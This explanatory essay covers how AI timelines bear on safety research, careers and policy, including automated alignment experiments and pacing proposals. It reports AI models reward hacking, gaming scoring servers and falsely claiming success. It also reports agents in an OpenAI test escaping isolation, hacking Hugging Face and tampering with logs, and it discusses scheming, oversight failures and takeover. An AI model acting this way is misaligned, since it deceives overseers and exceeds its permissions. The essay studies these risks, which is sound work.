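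Mowshowitz's test is that a plan must cope with both an intelligence explosion in 2027 and a later one. In the worked example, the eight-year project fails this test because it can't cope with an early explosion, and the one-year project also fails if the team has no idea what to do afterwards. A plan to do the one-year project first and then the eight-year one passes.

If each person had to pass the test, it would rule out every book and almost every doctorate. It makes more sense for a whole community, where some people prepare for 2027 and others for the 2030s. This is close to Ord's own recommendation that people specialise in different dates. But the test doesn't set how many people should prepare for each date, so a community could pass it with one person working on the late case.

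*Enough about AI timelines* goes further and suggests that anyone whose plans change with every new forecast should find a more robust project. That would save a lot of anxiety, but a robust project can also be mediocre. For example, new forecasts wouldn't change the value of a project that cuts the risk by 0.3 points whichever date is right, but at every probability in the worked example, at least one of the other two projects does better.

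### What a wrong date costs

A wrong date does more harm when it is harder to recover from. *Policy career planning* considers a six-year PhD defensible in normal times but says it "seems insane" if the next one to four years are critical. A student who starts one may have contributed very little if an intelligence explosion comes in year two. If it comes in year twelve instead, someone who skipped the PhD could still have enrolled a few years later, though probably with more difficulty. Students can also leave a PhD early, but this helps only if they get enough warning to do something useful instead.

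Most career decisions are less extreme. In an interview with Qureshi, Todd considered three timelines, from a couple of years to a few decades, and described how people could move into work on AI risk within months. Someone who makes such a quick move loses little if the explosion turns out to be late. An organisation can lose more. When 80,000 Hours chose to focus on AI, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that could fail. If it is wrong, it will have reduced its help for other problems it used to cover without good reason.

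Some people have changed their finances as well. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. He has not paid into his American retirement account for about ten years and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

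Even on that forecast, saving something for retirement can make sense. A 50% chance that nobody will live to retire roughly halves the value of each dollar saved, which is a reason to save less. But the first few thousand dollars of a pension are worth far more to a retired person than the last few thousand. Annapurna (2026) asked a forum, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One reply argued that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, when they would have their whole life ahead of them. The other suggested that people who fear AI will create a permanent underclass have a reason to save *more*.

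People who save too little mostly hurt themselves, but a failed forecast can damage a whole community's credibility. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, compared the community's slipping dates to Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars. The AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 that year. The post also said that AI could do little of practical value for businesses. That claim has held up poorly, but the concern about credibility does not depend on it.

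Even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated, about 60% of the events they gave a 40% chance would not happen, and much of the public would remember the named years as broken predictions. Ord remarks in *Broad Timelines* that most people take a named year as the time when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In the comments, he suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

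Commenters on the bubble post disagreed about how much harm a false alarm would do. One thought a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was more than enough to justify work on AI safety, since so few people were doing it. Others replied that the money might have gone to nuclear disarmament, and that restricting AI that was never going to be dangerous could slow economic growth and medical research. The 10% argument is therefore stronger for research, which mostly costs money, than for laws that would restrict everyone.

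Keeping quiet until the evidence is conclusive would protect the community's reputation only if the explosion comes late. Ord told Wiblin that he often argues with friends who are overconfident about short timelines, but he thinks government officials make the bigger mistake by paying far too little attention to the chance that AGI will arrive very soon.

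## Technical safety research under short timelines

If an intelligence explosion begins in 2027, safety researchers have about a year in which new technical work can still make a difference. That is very little time to solve alignment, so researchers who take the date seriously tend to aim only to make the next few generations of AI trustworthy enough to do the rest of the research. This goal favours work on current models and on automating safety research over theory, attempts to understand neural networks completely, and training people who will only be ready in five years.

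The agendas and strategy statements of 2025 and 2026 give the reasons for this shift, but its size is hard to estimate from them because hardly anyone publishes a list of dropped projects.

### Work on current models

The sooner an intelligence explosion comes, the more the AI that starts it will probably resemble current AI. A method that makes a 2026 model more honest may still work on a model that automates research in 2027, but it will probably be obsolete if the explosion comes in 2045.

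Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several projects of this kind. In one, researchers trained models to report behaviours they had learned during fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model acts. In another, they found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which complicates plans to run safety research with large teams of agents.

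Later models may not behave as well as current ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Safety work on current models is therefore a bet that its methods will still work on later models, at least on the first that can do research on their own.

Reward hacking has become a more urgent problem because it would directly undermine automated research. An AI reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing what the people who set the task wanted, for example by tampering with the tests its code should pass. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Fake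 safety results could do more harm than fake results in ordinary programming, because they might lead a company to deploy a dangerous model. Better graders, the programs or AI models that score an AI's work, would help with both training models not to reward hack and checking their output.

Evaluations of AI research ability are also more useful when timelines are short. Most published ones, such as METR's, measure how soon AI might automate AI research. Safety researchers also need to know which of their own tasks they can hand over to AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the code, documents and meeting notes from part of a real project, and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did.

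Someone also has to monitor the agents, which already produce more than people can read. AI can do some of the monitoring, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. Companies also need safeguards that limit the harm an untrusted model could do.

### Handing the research to AI

All this work supports a larger plan, older than the current forecasts, to have AI do most of the alignment research. In episode 24 of AXRP (2023), Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, sorted the tasks to delegate to AI into two groups. One was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments and looking at the results. The other was everything else alignment requires, including deciding which experiments would improve the oversight of AI or help people understand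 its inner workings.

Bowkis and colleagues, who worked at AISI, set out a typical version of the plan:

1. Researchers build an AI that can do experimental safety work, and establish that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of this AI work with people to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming.
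4. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to align and assess the next model.

People delegate more each time the cycle repeats. At first, AI writes code, designs tests and searches for misbehaviour, while people set the goals and write the safety assessment. Later, AI also proposes new lines of research and new ways to measure success, and writes more of the safety assessment. People end up overseeing the research by reading AI's reports, as a funding body does with its grant holders.

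The plan suits short timelines because nobody has to know today how to align a superintelligence. Each model only has to help align a successor slightly more capable than itself. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that the feedback loop for safety must outpace or restrain the one for capabilities at every stage.

The plan also needs each step to be very reliable. If every hand-over from one model to the next had an independent 95% chance of being sound, ten in a row would all be sound only about 60% of the time. At 99% each, all ten would be sound about 90% of the time. In a fast intelligence explosion, there could be many hand-overs within a year and little time to check any of them.

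### What automated researchers have achieved

The best-known test of the idea is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Chan and colleagues cite as a case of AI beating human experts at safety research. The experiment gave AI agents a miniature version of a problem that people will face if AI becomes smarter than they are. The agents had to get a strong model to perform well when its teacher was a weaker model that gave many wrong answers.

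The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the training closes:

performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best result − teacher's result)

The best result is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best result is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

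Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague starting direction from the researchers. The copies could share results on a forum and have their attempts scored by a server. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

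The agents had some advantages. Even at ten hours a day, the two researchers would have worked only 140 hours between them, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting their methods to that particular test. But much of what automation offers is cheap, continuous searching, and at $22 an hour a company could afford a lot of it.

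The results on other problems are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system. They found no significant improvement, but suspected that they had applied the method badly. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. The experiment doesn't show that the agents' discoveries improve real products.

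Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but none of them had predicted the tricks, even though they had chosen this problem for its single, objective score.

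*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August follow-up, tested more practical problems. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents' leading methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

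Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. This probably reflects how rarely untested ideas work more than the researchers' ability. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

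The last experiment comes closest to the hand-over plan. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt, after about 60 hours, needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

This is encouraging, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. A model that does well on ten measured faults could still have others that nobody measured.

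The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and also made the final judgement on suspicious cases, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating it is worst at recognising, and the true rate could be higher.

### Where the plan can break

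The plan could fail at the first step if the initial AI is scheming and people don't notice. It could then sabotage the research, or "poison" the training of its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. The research might also fail to find a way to align the next model, though people would then at least know they had a problem.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more that an AI with no bad intentions could do its best and the resulting safety assessment could still be convincing but wrong. This could happen because much of alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. Proving a theorem or writing working code is a "crisp" task, but judging whether a model that was honest in a hundred tests would stay honest with real power is fuzzy, and experts may all misjudge it in the same direction.

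Combining evidence is another fuzzy task, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose AI agents write ten papers about the next model, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would cut the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten papers rely on the same mistaken theory of how models work, they might provide no more evidence than a single result, which would leave the probability at 33%. Treating the results as independent would then make the overall assessment far too confident, even if every paper were careful and correct within its scope.

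Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, because training on human approval tends to leave behind the errors that reviewers miss, and because copies of one model share the same blind spots. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

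In most sciences, researchers eventually discover their errors by trying things out. Charlie Griffin of AISI argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that safety researchers may have few tasks where they can do this safely. For example, they could learn for certain whether a powerful model would seize control only by giving it the opportunity.

Capabilities researchers have fewer of these difficulties because they can usually measure whether a new model is better. If AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up fuzzy safety research, automation could make the overall situation worse. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas only because each test took half an hour. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and studying those would take much longer.

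Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation, because poor evaluation also holds back the automation of capabilities research and other valuable work. But it warns that these improvements might come too late in an intelligence explosion to help. One reader added that capabilities researchers can always check their work against something like revenue and can recover from a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement and may allow only one serious mistake.

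The 2026 experiments are good evidence that AI can take over safety work that can be scored reliably. They don't settle this disagreement, because neither study included the fuzzy tasks that the final decision to trust a model depends on.

### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary of the November 2026 interview with him. Beyond those generations, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

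"A few generations" is less reassuring than it sounds, because in an intelligence explosion they could pass within months.

Even if no single approach has a 50% chance of working, a combination might. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. Their failures probably aren't independent, since a superintelligence able to deceive people in one kind of test may be able to do so in others. People would also have to know which approach had worked before relying on it.

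The hope also requires that the AI doing the research be reasonably trustworthy from the start. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, write that companies are "not on track to align" one. If they are right, people may not be able to trust the first AI good enough to solve alignment with the problem.

Others disagree about how hard the problem is. In an August 2026 debate, published by the forum user gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, indicated that he strongly disagreed. Irving co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* and has since become chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. Evidently, someone can expect automating alignment to be difficult without thinking the problem is hopeless.

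### The standing of slower research

Short timelines may threaten agent foundations more than any other area of safety research. The field studies mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, and its supporters hope it will eventually show how to build an AI whose goals stay fixed as it grows more capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years the main home of this work. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), the institute argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's technical understanding would probably lead to human extinction. It calls for an aggressive policy response because it does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Someone can therefore consider theory essential and still conclude that there isn't enough time to finish it.

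A good argument for theory is that AI agents doing research will need something to work from. The August experiment gives this some support. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to reduce flattery, 98% of their methods built on an approach humans published in 2023. Removing the initial literature review cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the researchers ran each version only once. If future agents also rely this heavily on existing human work, a well-posed problem or useful concept that exists in 2027 could shape the work of thousands of them.

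The same study also contains evidence against this reply. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from an experienced researcher's idea. In the April experiment, vague starting directions from people had helped a great deal, because without them the agents all settled on similar ideas. The later agents may have needed less help. But both studies gave the agents a number to improve, and guidance is likely to matter more when nobody knows what to measure.

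Theoretical work may also get faster. AI has become extremely good at proving mathematical results, so a theorist who can state precisely what it would take to trust an AI may no longer have to spend years on the proof. The right statements to prove remain scarce, as Ord argues about mathematics in general.

The automation plan itself includes some theoretical work. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for fuzzy tasks. One is to train it on tasks that people can check and rely on the skills carrying over to fuzzy ones. This requires understanding when skills carry over, which they suggest studying through interpretability and learning theory. The other way is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Existing versions can't properly combine pieces of evidence that might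 all be wrong together. These theoretical questions are slow to answer, but someone planning for 2027 has at least as much reason to want answers as someone planning for 2040.

Ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network well enough to read its goals, is in a similar position. A complete account of a frontier model is unlikely within a year, so short timelines favour tools that take less work to develop and detect one particular thing. But partial results can be useful long before the full project succeeds. One of the best methods in the April experiment scored 0.93 by searching the strong model's internal activity for a direction that tracked the truth. In August, agents defending models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) edited an internal direction linked to refusal that people had identified in 2024.

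Byrnes, who doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, defends long-term work on different grounds. In a review of his research published on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, he wrote that he was still working on the same main threat as in 2019. If he is right, much of the work that people prioritise because of short timelines is aimed at the wrong kind of AI, which is a reason for some people to keep working on his problem even if most of the field expects him to be wrong.

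The usual argument for training newcomers, that they will be productive researchers in a few years, has become weaker. AI is also taking over the work they would normally start with. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments. Lermen concludes in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* that newcomers should spend more effort on the ideas behind the field, because AI can now carry out much of the research. He suggests testing them, without the internet or AI, on questions such as why training might make a system seek power.

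Universities still teach AI safety. In autumn 2026, Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* included classes on recursive self-improvement and on grading and reward hacking. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, was more theoretical and covered AI debate. A student who takes either course could be useful within months, at least for checking what AI researchers produce, so short timelines are a better argument against long degrees than against teaching people at all.

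Human intelligence enhancement is much harder to defend on any of the forecasts. Some people hope that smarter future generations could solve alignment where the present one cannot. But a child conceived in 2027 using embryo selection would turn 25 in about 2053, some 15 years after even Ord's median for transformative AI. Until then, the project would not produce partial results that AI researchers could build on, as an unfinished theory would. Enhancing adults might be quicker if someone found a way to do it. Otherwise, the idea makes sense only for people who think AI will take much longer than most forecasters expect, or that governments can hold it back for decades.

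## Risks and policies that gain or lose priority

Timelines affect policy as well as research. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 has reason to worry most about AI escaping human control, a powerful model being stolen, or a small group using one to seize power. Someone who expects AI to improve more steadily into the 2040s has more reason to plan for lost jobs, a slow decline in human influence, and institutions that need rebuilding.

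### What speed does to each danger

A fast intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely because people have less time to notice problems. Chan and colleagues add that people who hand research over to AI may lose the expertise to fix those problems. They cite an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

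OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. If AI were improving at ten times today's pace, it would advance as much during a month-long investigation as it now does in ten months. The findings might describe a model the company had already replaced.

The risk of theft depends more on the date. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is not strong enough, and that a very powerful system, or the techniques for building it, could well leak or be stolen. A company can fix much of this if it has until 2035, but may not be able to if it only has until 2027. Theft also makes the other dangers worse. If China stole a superintelligence in the middle of the explosion, the American companies could no longer slow down without falling behind, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

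A faster intelligence explosion increases the risk that a small group seizes power, because it magnifies small leads. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures, competitors and other countries can restrain an actor only while it cannot vastly out-think them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A loyal automated army would remove that check.

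Rapid AI progress also weakens defences that depend on the physical world. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Three developments could reduce the risks. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people some warning. AI could also speed up safety research, and if new capabilities spread quickly between companies, no single company would get far ahead.

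On a slower path, people have more time to deal with all these dangers, and other problems, such as mass unemployment, become relatively more important. Unemployment would probably rise more abruptly in a fast explosion, but new taxes or retraining programmes take years to set up, and a government that might lose control of AI next year has more urgent things to do. If AI replaces workers over 15 years, those policies have time to work.

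Gradual loss of human influence also takes time, so in a fast explosion something more sudden would probably happen first. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world where people voluntarily hand one job after another to more competent AI, because anyone who refuses falls behind competitors. Each step looks sensible, but eventually people have little say in their own governments, economies and cultures.

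| Danger | Early, fast explosion | Slower path |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | New models arrive before people understand the old ones | People can study each generation |
| Theft of models and secrets | Companies have little time to improve security | Security can catch up |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A lead of months may be decisive | Rivals can catch up |
| Job losses | More abrupt, but new policies would come too late | Policy can make a large difference |
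| Gradual loss of influence | A sharper loss probably comes first | Could become the main danger |

The last two rows show that a problem can deserve less priority in a fast explosion even if it is at least as large as in a slow one. *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, predicts that a slower timeline would reduce job losses as well as the other risks, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

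### Problems that could wait for AI's help

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. These people argue that if alignment fails, AI will take over and the other problems will no longer matter, while if it succeeds, aligned superintelligence can solve the rest.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a thought experiment in which the last century's technological and political changes are compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not have thought any faster, so they would probably have made worse decisions.

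They call the problems that an intelligence explosion would raise "grand challenges". To decide which ones can be left to aligned superintelligence, they ask whether a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, and whether the chance to do something about it will close before then. If the answer to either question is yes, people should start work now. Their answers are roughly as follows:

| Challenge | Why it can't simply wait |
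|---|---|
| AI takeover | Arrives before aligned superintelligence |
| New weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms | May arrive early |
| Persuasion and propaganda that damage public reasoning | May arrive early |
| Concentration of power | Arrives early, and chances to prevent it close |
| Regimes that use AI to lock in their values | Chances to act close early |
| Competition that rewards recklessness | Chances to act close early |
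| The rights and welfare of digital minds | Chances to act close early |
| Ownership of resources in space | Chances to act close early |

Some work loses priority. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand helps only until then. Nanotechnology is also expected to come late enough that most preparation for it can wait, although a few people should become experts in it now.

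Preventing a seizure of power cannot be left to superintelligence. The seizure could happen before superintelligence exists, because a less capable AI might be enough for people who already have money, authority or control of an AI company. Once they had won, they would control the superintelligence too, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. The chance to prevent this may also close early. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking over the government, but people will fight those rules once they know they stand to gain from a takeover.

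Space is a harder case because the main problem, who gets to claim other star systems, won't arise until late. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on the use of space by about 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes. Rules that countries agree on now could therefore still apply when AI makes settlement possible.

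Countries may also find it easier to agree to share while they don't know who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of getting everything and an 80% chance of getting nothing. A guaranteed fifth gives it the same amount on average, but most people would care far more about getting the first fifth than the last. If the value of a share rises with its square root, the guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20, so the country should agree to share. A country that has already won everything has no reason to share it.

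This test identifies problems that people can't leave to AI, but it doesn't show whether there is time to solve them. A space treaty might take five years to negotiate. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 could agree that the treaty matters and still work on something else. Rules about who inside an AI company can use its best models, and for what, are much quicker to write. Short timelines therefore favour problems that arrive early and have quick partial solutions.

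Some quick work could also make AI's help available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing procurement and privacy rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI in a crisis. During an intelligence explosion, getting good advice even a few months earlier could be very valuable.

### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking. They say governments should prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one.

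Visibility comes first on their list because companies use their best research systems internally before anyone outside sees them. A company could automate much of its research without the public knowing. Existing reporting rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, either do not cover this internal use well or do not specify what companies should measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report the following to officials and independent auditors:

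| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely is an explosion? | How much computing power, data, stubborn tasks and long training runs limit progress, and how the company divides research spending between people, experiments and AI labour |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI produces, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient |
| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to give research AI a wider role, where it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee it, and any incidents |

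Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. METR's investigation of Anthropic showed how much outsiders can learn this way, but also the limits of a voluntary arrangement, since the company redacted much of the evidence. A government with a legal right to the data could read it even if it were withheld from the public.

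Steering could mean making companies meet conditions before they continue, such as reliable monitoring of automated research, or limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues also want governments to be able to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and to keep some research systems on networks with no outside connection. To reduce the risk of war, they suggest that countries share information about incidents and develop ways to verify future agreements. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States recently took steps to establish an incident hotline with China.

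Adaptation includes emergency plans for sudden job losses, a geopolitical crisis or a loss of control. It also includes better medical defences and AI tools that help citizens, courts and legislatures detect when a government uses AI unlawfully. Many of these take years to build, so they are worth most if the explosion is late, even though people would need them most if it is early. Visibility is easier to achieve quickly, because the companies already have much of the data.

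### The case for a pause

Some of these steering measures would slow AI development, but Chan and colleagues ask governments only to consider and prepare them. Other people want a slowdown now, either by pausing frontier development temporarily or by continuing it at a slower pace.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so a long slowdown probably needs China's agreement. An American pause would buy time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland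 would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

The AI Futures Project describes the agreement it hopes for, Plan A, in its scenario *AI 2040*. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it do not survive, so neither side can use them to win a sudden race. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that this is a recommendation and not a prediction. They estimate that the deal delays superintelligence in this scenario from 2030 to 2040.

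A stricter alternative, known as Plan S, would hold off superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text for this. Plan S makes more sense if such a treaty can last and if training more capable models in the meantime would be more dangerous than useful. If the treaty will eventually fail, Plan A makes more sense, because the world would at least have learned something by then from carefully studying more capable AI.

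Christiano made a narrower proposal, telling Patel that companies should pause *algorithmic* progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants alignment to improve a great deal before companies continue.

Suppose a company builds a very powerful AI and then delays its release for a year to make it safe. Anyone who steals the AI during that year can start using it immediately, and the company would then have to choose between falling behind and releasing a model it doesn't trust. If the company secures its computers first, it can delay the release without losing its lead to someone who steals the model.

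Christiano's proposal to protect these secrets and Plan A's proposal to publish them apply to different circumstances. Secrecy protects a company's lead while others are racing, but under a deal that limits what anyone can train, openness helps countries check that the others are keeping to it.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees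 from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause protects the public from misuse but does little to prevent an intelligence explosion inside the company.

A six-week pause in pretraining is long by the AI industry's standards. A forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. But according to the AI Futures Project's model, the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate.

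The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods and use them in the delayed training run. The estimate also measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days and would go some way towards meeting Christiano's condition.

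Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The aim is to directly slow the feedback loop in which each new model helps build the next.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level of capability, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

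In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model with a 14-day waiting period and found that it delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The true delay could be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Limiting the computing power used for capabilities research would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research. In their example, a company uses 64% before the cap. Greenblatt's formula implies that cutting this share to 15% would roughly halve the pace of software progress if research labour stayed the same. The company could use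 most of the freed chips to serve paying customers, so the cap would cost it less than a complete halt.

These are the estimated effects of each measure:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 months |
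| 60–90-day waiting period | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| Plan A | Superintelligence | 10 years, in the scenario |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or people using its model, and METR's findings had just shown that the model could be badly wrong. The figures for waiting periods also rest on the generous assumption that every small improvement to a model has to wait. The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers, because it follows from how much research each measure stops.

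OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another kind of limit, based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but think other limits would work better. A company could game a perplexity limit, for example by making a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so has a high perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would also miss progress made after pretraining, where much of the automated research could take place.

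A more general weakness of voluntary measures is that the company can drop them. In September, after an earlier set of temporary changes, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies must use the extra time to build serious safeguards.

### Objections to slowing down

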